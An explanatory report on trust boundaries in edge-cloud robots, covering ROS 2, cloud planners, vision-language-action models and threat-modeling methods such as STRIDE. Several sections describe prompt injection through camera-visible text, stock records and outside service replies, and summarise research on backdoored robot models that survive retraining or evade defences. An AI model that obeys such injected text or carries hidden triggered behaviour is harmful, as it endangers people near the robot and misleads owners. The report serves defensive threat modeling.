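# Trust boundaries in edge-cloud robots and how a compromise spreads across them

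## How a robot's computing is split between body, edge and cloud

An edge-cloud robot runs its software in three places: on computers in its body, on a nearby server (the edge), and in data centres it reaches over the internet (the cloud). This lets a small, battery-powered robot use an AI model too large for its onboard computers. It also means that a command to move the robot's arm may come from another company's computer. Each such handover crosses a trust boundary, a point where data or commands pass between components that different parties control or that deserve different degrees of trust.

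Earlier robots needed less computing. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security and privacy in robots that use large AI models, distinguishes three generations. The first industrial robots repeated fixed paths in surroundings that hardly changed. The second generation could map a room and plan a collision-free route through it, but could not interpret a request like "clear away whatever is blocking the door". The third can interpret such requests because it uses foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on very broad data. A robot's own computer often cannot run the largest of these models well, so designers tend to leave them in the cloud and keep the rest closer to the motors.

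### What runs where

The on-board controller is the computer in the robot's body that turns commands into motor signals. It runs a loop that reads a joint's position, compares it with the intended position and adjusts the motor. A common method, PID control, computes the adjustment from the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Robots typically run these loops hundreds to thousands of times a second, which leaves a few milliseconds at most for each pass. If corrections come late or irregularly, the arm overshoots and may start to shake, and a legged robot may fall. Messages on an ordinary network don't always arrive within a millisecond, so this loop stays in the body.

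An edge server is a computer near the robot, often on the same site, that handles perception, planning or fleet management. A message over a good local network takes a few milliseconds, perhaps tens when the Wi-Fi is busy, and recognising the objects in a camera image usually adds tens more. The combined delay is too long for a motor control loop but short enough for updating a shared map, finding a crate in a picture, or deciding which of two robots enters a narrow aisle first. Some sources use the term differently. In *Agentic Edge AI*, the security company TrendAI uses "edge" to mean the device itself.

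The cloud model provider is the company that runs, on its own machines, the AI model the robot consults. A round trip to those machines usually takes tens of milliseconds, sometimes more than a hundred. The model's computing often takes longer, from a fraction of a second for a short answer to many seconds if the model reasons at length first. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on language models that operate robots, attributes the long gaps between commands to both slow thinking and limited internet speeds.

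*Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (Ali, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) also considers how long a request waits in a queue and the chance that the service is down. The review sorts a robot's decisions by time scale, from stabilisation in milliseconds to safety supervision in seconds, optimisation over minutes and learning over longer periods. The cloud suits the slower decisions and any that need a lot of data or involve many robots at once. Fast, safety-critical loops usually need to stay in the body or at the edge. TrendAI takes the stricter view that a well-designed device never relies on the cloud for an immediate safety decision, such as braking for an obstacle.

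### ROS 2 and DDS

The most common open framework for carrying messages between these programs is ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System. Despite its name, it is a set of libraries and tools that runs on an ordinary operating system such as Linux.

A ROS 2 robot's software consists of many small programs called nodes, each with its own job, such as reading the camera, building the map or driving the wheels. Nodes exchange data through named channels called topics. The camera node publishes images on a topic, and every node that subscribes to the topic gets a copy. Publishers and subscribers do not need each other's identities. ROS 2 also has services, for requests that need one reply, and actions, for longer jobs such as driving to a shelf, where the requesting node can receive progress reports and cancel the job.

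Underneath, a messaging standard called DDS (Data Distribution Service) usually carries the data. It also handles discovery, the process by which nodes find each other. When a node starts, its DDS software announces itself on the local network and lists the topics it offers and wants. The DDS software of the other nodes compares that list with its own, and matching nodes then exchange data directly. DDS doesn't need the central register that the first version of ROS used for discovery. An engineer can plug in a new camera and receive its pictures without editing any addresses, but an unauthorized node can join just as easily if nobody has switched on the security features.

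This kind of discovery normally works only within the local network. To reach a cloud model, the robot or the edge server usually opens an ordinary encrypted web connection, much as a phone app does.

### Models that plan and models that move

Two kinds of AI model turn up in these robots, and they produce quite different things. Gong and colleagues describe the path from request to movement as a chain of functions. In slightly simplified form:

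- plan = G(instruction, observations)
- action = Π(observations, plan)
- motor command = K(action, current state of the body)

The planner does the first step, G, which turns a task into a sequence of robot actions. In recent robots it is often a language model, or a vision-language model that also accepts images. It outputs text or a structured list, such as "drive to shelf 14, grasp the blue crate", and other software works out the movements.

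A vision-language-action model (VLA) covers G and Π together. It takes camera images and an instruction and directly outputs movements as numbers, such as target joint angles or a small displacement of the hand. Many of these models produce a short burst of movements at a time, which the on-board controller carries out while the model computes the next burst. A person or a simple program can read a plan before the robot acts on it, but a stream of joint angles is much harder to judge because it doesn't state what the robot is trying to do. Many robots use a planner to choose the steps and a VLA to carry them out.

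### The split in practice

Guo and Li (2026), in *An Intelligent Cloud–Edge Multimodal Interaction System for Robots*, built a simple version around TonyPi, a small humanoid with modest computing power. The robot records speech and images, converts the speech to text, compresses the pictures and sends everything to the cloud. There, one model detects hand gestures, a vision-language model describes the scene, and a language model combines the results into a list of actions. A rule engine checks that the actions are compatible before the list goes back to the robot, which looks up the matching motions and performs them. (The "edge" in their title is the robot; there is no server in between.)

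The robot carried out 95% of single-action commands, 88% of composite commands and 82% of commands that depended on vision. Communication delays were among the main causes of failure in the vision commands. The vision-language model took about 210 milliseconds on average to respond, during which a motor loop running 1,000 times a second would complete about 210 cycles. The design can tolerate this delay because the cloud only chooses among motions the robot can already perform.

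*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a bigger system from Google DeepMind, with three models and more ways to divide the work. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is the planner. It handles conversation, monitors the room, breaks a task into steps and tracks progress over several minutes. Developers access it through Google's online platforms. Gemini Robotics 2 is a VLA that converts images and language into motor control for a whole humanoid. On-Device 2 is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot, for places where network delay is unacceptable or there is no internet. It can adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

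Running the model on the robot removes the trip to the cloud and leaves the robot with one fewer party whose messages it has to trust. However, when Google released the first on-device version of Gemini for robots in 2025, the cloud version still did better on especially complex reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini on device*.

### How well general language models can now drive robots

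Until recently, language models in robots were almost always limited to planning, but that is changing quickly. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, but across all the models only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry reached the washing machine.

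Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) similarly reports that general language models now rank first and second in the company's index of robot-control benchmarks, ahead of every model designed specifically for robots. It also notes that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

A language model's performance seems to depend heavily on how it connects to the robot's body. In tests that predate the newest models, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they drove the joints directly and did much better when they supervised a purpose-trained controller. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, got a rather different result with a real two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra, steering from camera images, succeeded 90% of the time on a test of picking the right object, against 30% for conventional control software. When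 the same model could only choose among preset motions from their text descriptions, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easier test. The robots, tasks and models differ too much to say which arrangement is better in general. Direct steering was expensive, at about $5 an episode, and needed adjustments to cope with the delay.

Factories are still trying out the older pairing of a planner with a VLA. Google DeepMind announced its newest VLA in November 2026, in Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed. The ER model followed the workflow and the VLA moved the arms and hands. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the success rate as 96% but adds that Google did not disclose the number of attempts or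 how long the task took, which makes the figure hard to compare with others.

### A warehouse robot, from spoken task to moving arm

In a hypothetical but ordinary setup, a warehouse owns a wheeled robot with an arm and an edge server that manages the whole fleet. It rents a planner from a cloud provider, and the robot's maker keeps a maintenance link to the robot. When a worker asks the robot to bring the blue crate from shelf 14 to packing table 3, the data flow as follows.

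1. The robot's microphone records the request. The on-board computer sends the audio to the edge server, which turns it into text.
2. The robot's cameras and laser scanner send images and distances to the edge server, which works out where the robot is and what is in front of it.
3. The edge server looks up the crate in the warehouse's stock database.
4. The edge server sends the cloud planner the request, a camera image, the stock record and a list of actions the robot can perform.
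5. The planner sends back a plan: drive to shelf 14, find the blue crate, grasp it, drive to table 3, put it down.
6. The fleet software on the edge server checks that the aisle is free and passes the steps to the robot one at a time, as ROS 2 messages.
7. For a driving step, navigation software in the body turns the destination into wheel speeds. For the grasp, a small VLA on the robot turns camera images and the words "grasp the blue crate" into joint positions.
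8. The on-board controller turns those numbers into motor signals, and the wheels or the arm move.
9. Sensors report the result to the edge server, which sends the planner a summary. The planner may then change the remaining steps.

The maintenance link carries logs out to the maker and brings in software updates and new model files. The maker's technicians can also use it to open a remote session and look for faults. None of this traffic passes through the planner or the fleet software. The robot also has a safety-rated controller, which is separate and certified and can stop or limit the robot whatever commands the other software sends. Outside suppliers print the labels on the crates, so the camera images also contain text written by people outside the warehouse.

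Three terms from computer security apply to each of these flows. Authentication means establishing who sent a message. Authorisation means deciding whether that sender may do what the message asks. Integrity means that nobody has altered a message or file without permission, in transit or in storage.

A message can pass one of these tests and fail another. The plan in step 5 might genuinely come from the cloud provider and arrive unaltered, yet still send the robot into an aisle that the planner is not authorized to use. A working robot may have very few of these protections. Guo and Li checked message formats and whether actions were compatible, and their rule engine rejected 90% of the invalid combinations they tried. They did not implement authenticated and encrypted communication or access control, which they said a production version should add.

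## What a trust boundary is

The warehouse worker, the edge server, the cloud planner and the manufacturer's technician can all send the robot requests. Security engineers call each of them a principal, meaning a person, program, device or organisation whose requests a system must decide whether to grant. A trust boundary separates parts of the system that differ in who controls them or how much trust they deserve. A particular flow across a boundary, such as a plan returned from the cloud, is called a crossing.

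Most published definitions of a trust boundary identify the same places in different words. A contributor to Threat Modeling Connect's *What makes trust boundaries a challenging concept?* gives the shortest: "A boundary is where principals can interact." *Threat Modeling the MARA Robot*, an analysis of a modular industrial arm by the robot security company Alias Robotics, uses nearly the same definition but adds that the principals have different privileges. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* instead describes a trust boundary as separating areas with different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network, or two programs on one computer.

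The definitions disagree about whether a boundary separates programs that share a computer. Leviathan Security's *The Calculus of Threat Modeling* defines a principal by what it can access, so programs that run under one identity with no protection from each other count as a single principal. Suppose the warehouse buys an object tracker and installs it under the same account as its own navigation software. By Leviathan's definition, there is no boundary between the two programs because the computer doesn't enforce one. *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019) sorts components by who built and vetted them, so it would place a boundary there to show where one ought to be enforced.

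Adam Shostack, who wrote a widely used textbook on finding threats in software designs, traces this confusion to the word "boundary" in Shostack + Friends' *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*. Engineers use the word for a place, for the policy that should apply there, and for the mechanism that enforces the policy. In this report it means the place, so a boundary can exist with nothing guarding it.

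For robots that use AI models, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) places a boundary wherever information passes into a part of the system with more power to decide or act. For example, a camera image becomes a description of the scene, the description shapes a plan, and the plan becomes movement. On this view, a boundary can separate two processing stages that have the same owner and run on the same machine.

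The term "trust boundary" is about twenty years old. In Shostack + Friends' *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, Shostack found no mention of it in the 2002 edition of Microsoft's *Writing Secure Code*, but found a proper definition in the 2003 edition. Some of Shostack's students got stuck on what "trust" meant, and the next edition of the textbook, due in January 2027, just uses "boundary".

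### Trusted and trustworthy

In computer security, a part is trusted if its failure can break the system's security, and trustworthy if it won't fail. Untested braking software is trusted as soon as somebody installs it, because people will get hurt if it goes wrong, even though nobody has shown that it is trustworthy.

A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts its security depends on. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes it as a small amount of software and hardware, separate from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. Keeping the base small makes it easier to examine. The paper also says the rest of the system should be "fail-secure", so that a fault outside the base may block a request that should have gone through but never lets through one that shouldn't. For a robot, that would mean a faulty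 planner outside the base can leave a crate undelivered but can't drive the robot into somebody.

Moulard and colleagues use "trusted" more loosely, for components that the robot's owner or vetted partners developed, built, tested and deployed. Their example of a non-trusted component is a third-party object tracker on a robot that follows a target and speeds up as the target gets further away. A malicious tracker can report that the target is very far away, which will make the robot accelerate suddenly and may hurt someone. In the strict sense, the robot trusts this tracker completely, even if its designers label it non-trusted.

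Cloud planners raise the same problem. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) analyses a robot that gets its plans from a language model in the cloud. The paper treats the model as an untrusted advisor, any of whose output could be wrong or unsafe. But in the design it studies, nothing between the user and the motors independently checks whether a plan is safe, so, as the paper points out, safety depends entirely on the model. Treating the model as untrusted is a good start, but it makes the robot safer only if something checks the plans.

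### Four lines that are easy to mistake for it

The edge of a network is often a trust boundary. Microsoft's *Trust boundary* gives firewalls as an example, and in the warehouse, requests to the cloud planner leave the local network and the owner's control at the same point. But many boundaries lie well inside the network. On the TurtleBot 3, a small robot that Moulard and colleagues examined, a node that joins while ROS 2's security features are off can set the robot's speed. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), a study of the four-legged Unitree Go2, describes local relay services that accepted forged commands.

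Operating systems use privilege levels to limit what a program may access. Moulard and colleagues recommend running each ROS 2 node under its own account with very few permissions. If the warehouse runs its bought-in tracker this way, the privilege level and the trust boundary coincide. The two don't always coincide. Microsoft says that the step from administrator to kernel, the core of the operating system, is not a security boundary in Windows, because an administrator can switch off the protections. So a technician who logs in to a robot's Windows computer as administrator crosses a boundary at the login, but not when moving from administrator to kernel.

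("Security boundary" is Microsoft's own term, and a narrower one. According to Leviathan Security, it has come to mean a trust boundary that Microsoft has defended robustly for a long time. Shostack dislikes the idea that a boundary exists only once a company commits to defending it.)

A physical safety zone is the area where a moving robot could hit someone, often marked by a fence or monitored by a laser scanner. A trust boundary instead concerns who could make the robot do something. Moulard and colleagues suggest that, where possible, only people standing next to a robot should be able to administer it. If the only port for doing so is inside a locked cage, the cage door is both a safety boundary and a trust boundary. However, the cloud planner can still move the arm from outside the cage.

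A trust boundary can lie within a single organisation, although it is most easily mistaken for the border between two, because contracts already mark that border. The warehouse and its cloud provider are separate companies with a real trust boundary between them. But a robot's joint limits, which set how far its joints may turn, usually sit in a file on the robot, and Moulard and colleagues warn that an attacker who gets into the file system could remove them and wreck the robot. Even if the warehouse owns the file, the robot and the software that reads the file, there is a trust boundary if more people or programs can edit the file than should be able to change how far the arm bends.

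Moulard and colleagues would put a driver from a carefully vetted partner in the same zone as the owner's code. That seems reasonable if the owner has inspected the driver and its version is fixed. But if the partner can still send updates, another party controls part of the robot, so the boundary remains.

### Suppose the other side is hostile

When it is unclear whether a connection crosses a trust boundary, one test is to assume the other side is hostile and ask what it could make this side do. If the other side could cause something it shouldn't be able to, there is a trust boundary, and it needs guarding.

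The test is a compressed form of Leviathan Security's method, which treats a system as a set of characters who ideally act in good faith and then asks what happens if they don't. The analyst starts with the principals outside the team's control, such as internet users. After that, the analyst assumes that the attacker controls each of the other parts in turn and repeats the exercise. Leviathan offers a rough estimate of how serious each threat is:

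severity ≈ difference in privilege × complexity of the interface

The difference in privilege is the importance of everything the victim can reach and the attacker can't. Complexity matters because elaborate, custom-built interfaces are easier to break. A joystick and a language-model planner might both be able to drive the same robot, but the planner's connection scores higher because it carries free-form plans instead of a few numbers. These scores are rough, and Leviathan itself sorts the results into only three colours.

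In the warehouse, an attacker who controls the stock database could send the robot to the wrong shelf. The attacker might also be able to influence the robot in other ways, because the edge server passes the stock record to a language model, which may follow instructions hidden in the product description. If the maker's log server only receives logs, the maker can use it to learn a lot about the warehouse but can't make the robot do anything. However, the maintenance link also carries software updates, which a hostile maker could use to change almost everything the robot does.

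The test also applies in the other direction. A hostile robot could falsely report to the edge server that it had avoided an obstacle, and the planner would base its next steps on that report.

The test ignores how likely the other side is to turn hostile, which matters when money for security is short. Designers also have to stop applying it at some point, because a robot that can rely on nothing can't do anything. The parts they still trust make up the trusted computing base, and applying the test at least makes them write down what those parts are. Microsoft's guide recommends that designers challenge the assumption that cloud services are inherently trustworthy.

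### What a crossing has to settle

Suppose the fleet software sends the robot a command across the trust boundary to drive to shelf 14. An attacker could abuse this crossing in several ways, and each requires a different check.

An outsider could pose as the fleet software or alter a genuine command in transit. Authentication and integrity checks defend against these attacks. Lampson and colleagues write that authentication answers the question "Who said this?"

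A genuine sender can also request something it isn't allowed to do. For example, a joystick program may set the wheel speeds but shouldn't install software. Authorisation is the check that catches such requests. In the design that Nagaraja and colleagues analyse, the edge server doesn't check permissions for each mission, so it might carry out skills that the language model requests even when they go beyond the current mission.

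It also matters whether the receiver treats the message's contents only as data. A shelf number is harmless if the receiving software only looks it up in a table. But if the software runs the text as a program, or a language model takes it as an order (prompt injection), the sender gains a power that nobody granted. Part of Shostack's answer is attenuation, which means making something less powerful. Programs pass each other messages instead of scripts, because a script would give the sender too much power over the receiver. Liu and colleagues observe that foundation models have made this harder, since signs in a room, web pages and old conversations can now affect what a robot does.

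A command can pass all three checks and still be dangerous, so a robot also needs to check whether the action is safe now. "Drive forward two metres" may be safe when it is first sent, but a minute later someone is kneeling in the aisle. Nagaraja and colleagues warn that an attacker could record a valid command and replay it when it is no longer safe, and that a well-formed plan could order full speed in a confined space. Timing matters less in the setting Lampson and colleagues had in mind, where the usual request is to read a file. Credentials expire in their scheme, but their formal theory leaves out timeliness.

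The four questions are who sent this, whether they may ask it, whether the receiver is treating it as mere data, and whether the action is safe now. They concern what comes in, so they don't cover every problem at a boundary. For example, a provider could keep the camera images it receives, or an attacker could jam the Wi-Fi. The safety question still applies when messages stop arriving. Nagaraja and colleagues note that a robot without a fail-safe might continue its last action indefinitely after losing its connection.

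### Encrypted links, shared bodies and printed labels

A robot needs to check commands even when they arrive over an encrypted link from its maker's own cloud. Lampson and colleagues explain that a program receives messages only through channels, such as a wire or an encrypted connection, and never directly from a person, so it has to determine whom each channel "speaks for". Successful decryption shows that a message came from someone who holds the right key. If the maker's cloud holds the key, decryption shows that the cloud sent the command but not who asked the cloud to send it.

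*Beyond Model Jailbreak* found that attackers could hijack accounts or revoke ownership of the Unitree Go2 because of how the cloud tied a robot to its owner's account. Encryption alone can't stop a hijacker whose commands arrive from the maker's real cloud. Lampson and colleagues suggest recording a request's whole route, as in "Abadi working through a remote machine". A robot could likewise require "this technician, through the maker's cloud", and give that combination fewer rights than the technician would have standing beside the robot.

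Trust boundaries are harder to place when one robot contains two computers. The TurtleBot 3 has a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer, connected by a cable to a separate board that drives the motors. Moulard and colleagues consider an attacker who reaches the cable and alters the motor commands. Nagaraja and colleagues describe a similar attack on the cable between a camera and the robot's computer, where added hardware can change the pictures before any software receives them. They still draw one boundary around the entire robot, which keeps their diagram manageable.

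Under the definition used here, a boundary separates the TurtleBot's two computers because the Raspberry Pi is on the network and runs other people's software, while the motor board does a much narrower job. Whether that boundary is worth defending separately depends on how the motor board handles commands. If it executes every command, the Raspberry Pi "dominates" it in Leviathan's terms, and an attacker who has taken over the Raspberry Pi doesn't need to attack the motor board. A safety-rated controller, by contrast, can reject commands, so the boundary around it may be the most important one in the robot, even if the controller is only a few centimetres from the computer that sends them.

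Nagaraja and colleagues model the physical environment as an external entity, because the robot's sensors take information from it and someone can falsify what they detect. The environment makes no requests, though, so it is odd to call it a principal. It may be simpler to treat the scene as a channel that anyone able to put something in front of the camera can write to. The principals behind that channel then include the suppliers who print the warehouse's crate labels.

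Liu and colleagues distinguish two ways of abusing this channel. An attacker can interfere with the raw signal, for example by shining light into the camera, so that the robot perceives something false. An attacker can also put up a sign that the robot reads correctly but wrongly treats as an order. A robot can't reject all input from the scene, because it has to respond to things like a pallet blocking its way, and it usually can't tell who wrote a sign. A sensible rule is for the robot to treat what it sees as information and not as instructions, though a language model may not reliably keep the two apart.

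### When the provider's model runs on the robot

If the warehouse copies the provider's model onto the robot, the plans no longer come from another company's computer. Nagaraja and colleagues say that this merges two crossings, the edge server's exchange with the cloud model and its wireless link to the robot, into a single trust boundary. It also removes attacks on the network path to the model. They mention as a drawback that a computer with limited resources must then do all the processing.

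They are right about the network, but their analysis doesn't show whether the provider also loses its influence. It excludes poisoned training data and tampering with the model before delivery, and any remaining influence would come through those.

A provider that hosts the model can read every request, replace the model overnight, answer one customer differently from the rest, or cut off the service. An attacker who breaks into its servers might be able to do the same. Neither can do any of this to a copy that never contacts the provider, but that copy still contains everything the model learned in training, including anything someone hid there.

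Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, tested how durable such a hidden behaviour can be. They altered vision-language-action models so that they worked normally until a particular everyday object came into view. They then trained the models further on clean data, as an owner would when adapting a model to a new task. The behaviour mostly survived, with an average success rate of 91.0% in simulation and 79.8% on a real robot arm, against 38.8% and 36.6% for an earlier method. In one set of simulations, the altered models completed 95.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 96.4% for unaltered ones, so an owner would have had little reason to be suspicious.

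The 79.8% score measures how far the robot's normal success rate falls when the object is present, with a deduction if the model also works badly without it. The robot usually failed at its task, but the score doesn't measure whether it made a particular harmful movement. The real-robot tests covered three tabletop tasks on one type of arm. Zhou and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had full control of the model before release, which a provider has and most outsiders don't. Their work demonstrates that the attack is possible but gives no evidence that any provider has carried it out.

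A fixed on-board model is easier to test than a hosted one, because the owner can run the same model through thousands of trials knowing that it won't change the next day. This testing should catch ordinary faults, but it is less help against behaviour designed to stay hidden. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes experiments with hidden behaviours built so that a spoken or written instruction could suppress them even while the physical trigger was present. On one model with 7 billion parameters, these behaviours got past all three defences tested.

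Copying the model onto the robot therefore moves the provider's trust boundary without removing it. Data from the provider used to cross the boundary with every plan, and now it crosses whenever the owner installs a model file. That may well be a good trade, since deliveries are rare and the owner chooses when to accept one. But the owner can check a short plan such as "drive to shelf 14" before the robot moves, whereas nobody can tell what the robot will do by reading the billions of numbers in a model file. The owner still needs to check the model's plans, even though they now come from inside the robot.

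## How trust boundaries are found in a particular robot

Engineers usually look for a robot's trust boundaries by drawing a data flow diagram, which shows the parts that handle data and the routes the data takes between them. They mark who controls each part, find every flow that passes from one party to another, and ask six standard questions about what could go wrong there. *Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, 2006) describes Microsoft's version of the method, which was designed for ordinary business software but needs few changes for a robot.

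### Drawing the diagram

The diagram uses five symbols. A circle stands for a process, or running program, such as the warehouse robot's navigation software. Two parallel lines stand for a data store, such as the stock database. An arrow stands for a data flow. A rectangle stands for an external entity, which is a person or system outside the designer's control, such as the worker or the cloud planner. A dotted line marks a trust boundary. Microsoft now recommends labelling each arrow with the type of data and the protocol that carries it, so one arrow might be labelled "plan, encrypted web connection" and another "wheel speed, DDS".

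Hernan and colleagues give rules for spotting an incomplete drawing. Data can't come from nowhere or vanish, so every data store needs a writer and a reader. Their first drawing showed sales figures going into a database but left out the reader, because the customer had never mentioned it. Data also can't go directly from a person's head to a disk, so the drawing must show a program in between. Similar parts inside the same boundary can share one circle, which keeps the drawing readable.

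They also changed how they drew the salespeople's laptops. The first version showed the company's programs running on them. The second showed only an external entity, because an attacker who has a laptop doesn't need to use the company's programs. The cloud planner is better drawn this way too, as a plain rectangle, to remind the designer that it could send back anything. A designer who draws the provider's safety filter as a circle inside the system can easily start relying on it.

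The next step is to list who controls each part, which isn't always the owner. It helps to ask who can change the part's software and who can change its settings. The warehouse owns its edge server and its robot, but the robot's maker can replace the robot's software, so both the warehouse and the maker go on the list for the robot.

Every flow between parts with different names crosses a trust boundary. Flows that stay inside a boundary also deserve some attention. Hernan and colleagues imagine a security theorist who sees no reason to worry about them and a practitioner who replies that anything can fail. They sympathise with both and suggest spending more effort on the more exposed flows. They add that the drawing may be wrong, for example if a database that everyone assumed was on the same computer is actually on another.

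### Six questions for each crossing

The six questions go by the acronym STRIDE. Each threat is the failure of a property that the system ought to have.

| Threat | Property that fails | Example in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger's laptop poses as the fleet software |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes the destination in a plan on its way to the robot |
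| Repudiation | Non-repudiation (nobody can plausibly deny what they did) | A technician raises a speed limit and no record shows who did it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An outsider sees the camera images that go to the cloud |
| Denial of service | Availability | Jammed Wi-Fi cuts the robot off from new commands |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A program that should only read the map starts driving the wheels |

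STRIDE per element is one of two ways to work through these questions. Analysts visit each symbol on the diagram and ask only the questions that apply to its type. All six apply to a process. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to a data flow, while spoofing and repudiation apply to an external entity. For data stores, Hernan and colleagues list the same three threats as for data flows. Nagaraja and colleagues add repudiation, which makes sense because the record of who did what is usually kept in a stored log.

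In STRIDE per interaction, the analyst examines a flow together with the parts at both ends. For the plan that the cloud planner returns to the edge server, the analyst asks whether a fake planner could have sent it, whether someone could have altered it on the way, and whether its contents could make the edge server do something other than follow a plan. The analyst then asks similar questions about the same server when it receives a camera image. This is somewhat repetitive, but it ties each threat to a particular crossing.

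There is little evidence that either way works better. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022), 45 master's students analysed a home monitoring system. Groups using the two variants did not differ significantly in how many correct threats they found in the time they had or in the share of their threats that were correct, but the experiment couldn't show that the variants were equivalent either. STRIDE's documentation recommends the per-interaction variant for experts, but the students who used it did slightly better, if anything. Both groups found fewer repudiation and elevation-of-privilege threats than threats of the other four kinds. Most of the students were new to the method, so the results may not carry over to professional teams.

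### A robot that consults a cloud model

In April 2026 Nagaraja and colleagues applied STRIDE per interaction to a ground robot that gets its plans from a language model in the cloud. They count safe physical behaviour as a security objective alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability. Their diagram has two trust boundaries, one around the edge server and one around the robot.

The edge server contains five processes. One takes requests from the user, one turns camera and sensor data into a description of the scene, one assembles the prompt, one exchanges messages with the language model, and the fifth, an orchestrator, turns the returned plan into commands. Three data stores hold the state of the current task, the list of skills the robot can use, and the standing instructions and safety rules for the model. The whole robot is a single process.

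Everything else lies outside both boundaries: the user, the cloud model, a fixed camera overlooking the workspace, an outside information service and the physical surroundings. Data crosses the boundaries in six places, where Nagaraja and colleagues look for three classes of threat. Conventional cyber threats include stolen passwords and altered messages. Adversarial threats are inputs crafted to make a machine-learning model misperceive something. Conversational threats, such as prompt injection, attack a model through its language input.

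| Crossing | What passes | Conventional threats | Adversarial threats | Conversational threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. User and edge server | Tasks in, status reports out | Stolen login, altered task or status report | None listed | Instructions meant to override the model's rules |
| 2. Edge server and cloud model | Prompt out, plan back | Fake model service, altered plan | None listed | Unsafe plan, leaked safety rules |
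| 3. Fixed camera to edge server | Video | Fake or altered video | Images that hide people or barriers from the software | Text in view that the model takes as an instruction |
| 4. Information service and edge server, or information service and cloud model | Maps, weather, site information | False data from a fake or compromised service | None listed | Instructions hidden in the service's reply |
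| 5. Edge server and robot, over wireless | Commands out, status and sensor data back | Altered or replayed commands, jamming | Sensor data altered to mislead object recognition | Text seen by the robot's camera, unsafe plans passed on as commands |
| 6. Robot and surroundings | Movement out, observations in | False GPS signals | Deceptive patches, phantom laser readings | Text placed where the robot will see it |

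All three classes of attack in the table apply to the crossings that carry sensor data. One class can be overlooked there because different specialists tend to handle each, and each has its own public catalogue: MITRE ATT&CK for conventional attacks, MITRE ATLAS for attacks on machine learning, and the OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications. For example, a network engineer who encrypts the wireless link might not consider an attack through a sign in the camera images it carries.

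Crossing 4 has two routes, one of which never reaches the edge server or the robot. While working on a plan, the cloud model may query an outside service, and the edge server can't observe the exchange. Strictly, this flow crosses neither of the two boundaries in the diagram, but Nagaraja and colleagues include it because the reply can shape the plan. This is a good reason to look for flows that pass from one party to another anywhere in the system, not only those that reach the owner's equipment.

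Repudiation comes up at every crossing because none of the components keeps a log that would reveal tampering, and the cloud provider supplies no proof of which answer its model gave. After an accident, investigators couldn't tell whether to blame the operator, the model, a sensor or someone on the network.

The conversational threats fit STRIDE less well. Nagaraja and colleagues class prompt injection as tampering, even when an authorised user types the malicious instruction and nobody alters it afterwards. Hernan and colleagues had a similar problem with their sales system and advised, "Don't get too hung up over the terminology." That advice is reasonable as long as the threat is listed, but an analyst who takes "tampering" to mean altering a message in transit could miss it. The forthcoming edition of Shostack's textbook has a separate chapter on threats to language models, according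 to the contents in Shostack's *Supplemental materials for Threat Modeling*.

Nagaraja and colleagues assume that the edge server's programs share one computer and one administrator, so they draw no boundary between them. But they warn that an attacker could use a malformed image to exploit a flaw in the image software and run code on the server. If so, a boundary between the image software and the orchestrator would be worth adding, because the orchestrator commands the robot and the image software does not need to.

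In their analysis of a single robot, Nagaraja and colleagues trace three routes from a crossing to an unsafe movement. They base each route on at least one published attack but haven't tried any of them on hardware with this design. They exclude tampering with the model, fleets of robots, and attackers who already have privileged access, and they don't rank the threats by likelihood or severity. For the warehouse, the most important omission may be the robot's maker. It isn't among the external entities, and none of the six crossings carries a software update or a technician's remote session.

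### Earlier threat models and industrial zones

The ROS 2 threat model by Moulard and colleagues dates from 2019, before language models became common as planners, but it covers maintenance. It starts by listing who interacts with the robot, what needs protecting, and how an attacker could get in. The entry points include network messages, sensors, administration tools, the system that delivers new software, and the sockets on the robot's computer. The model sorts people and outside systems partly by whether they are next to the robot, since people nearby could get hurt. One of the outside systems is a cloud service that sends commands automatically, such as a motion planner.

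For each threat to the TurtleBot 3, Moulard and colleagues record whether it remains after the owner switches on ROS 2's security features. This is more useful than a bare list of threats because the owner can see what one common precaution leaves unsolved. For example, an attacker who has stolen a node's credentials can still pose as the joystick and force the robot to stop.

The same document analyses MARA, an industrial arm from Acutronic Robotics in which every joint has its own computer and runs ROS 2. It divides the system into five trust zones:

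- the manufacturer's firmware development
- the server that stores updates
- the arm itself
- the industrial computer that commands the arm
- the place where the customer writes software for its tasks

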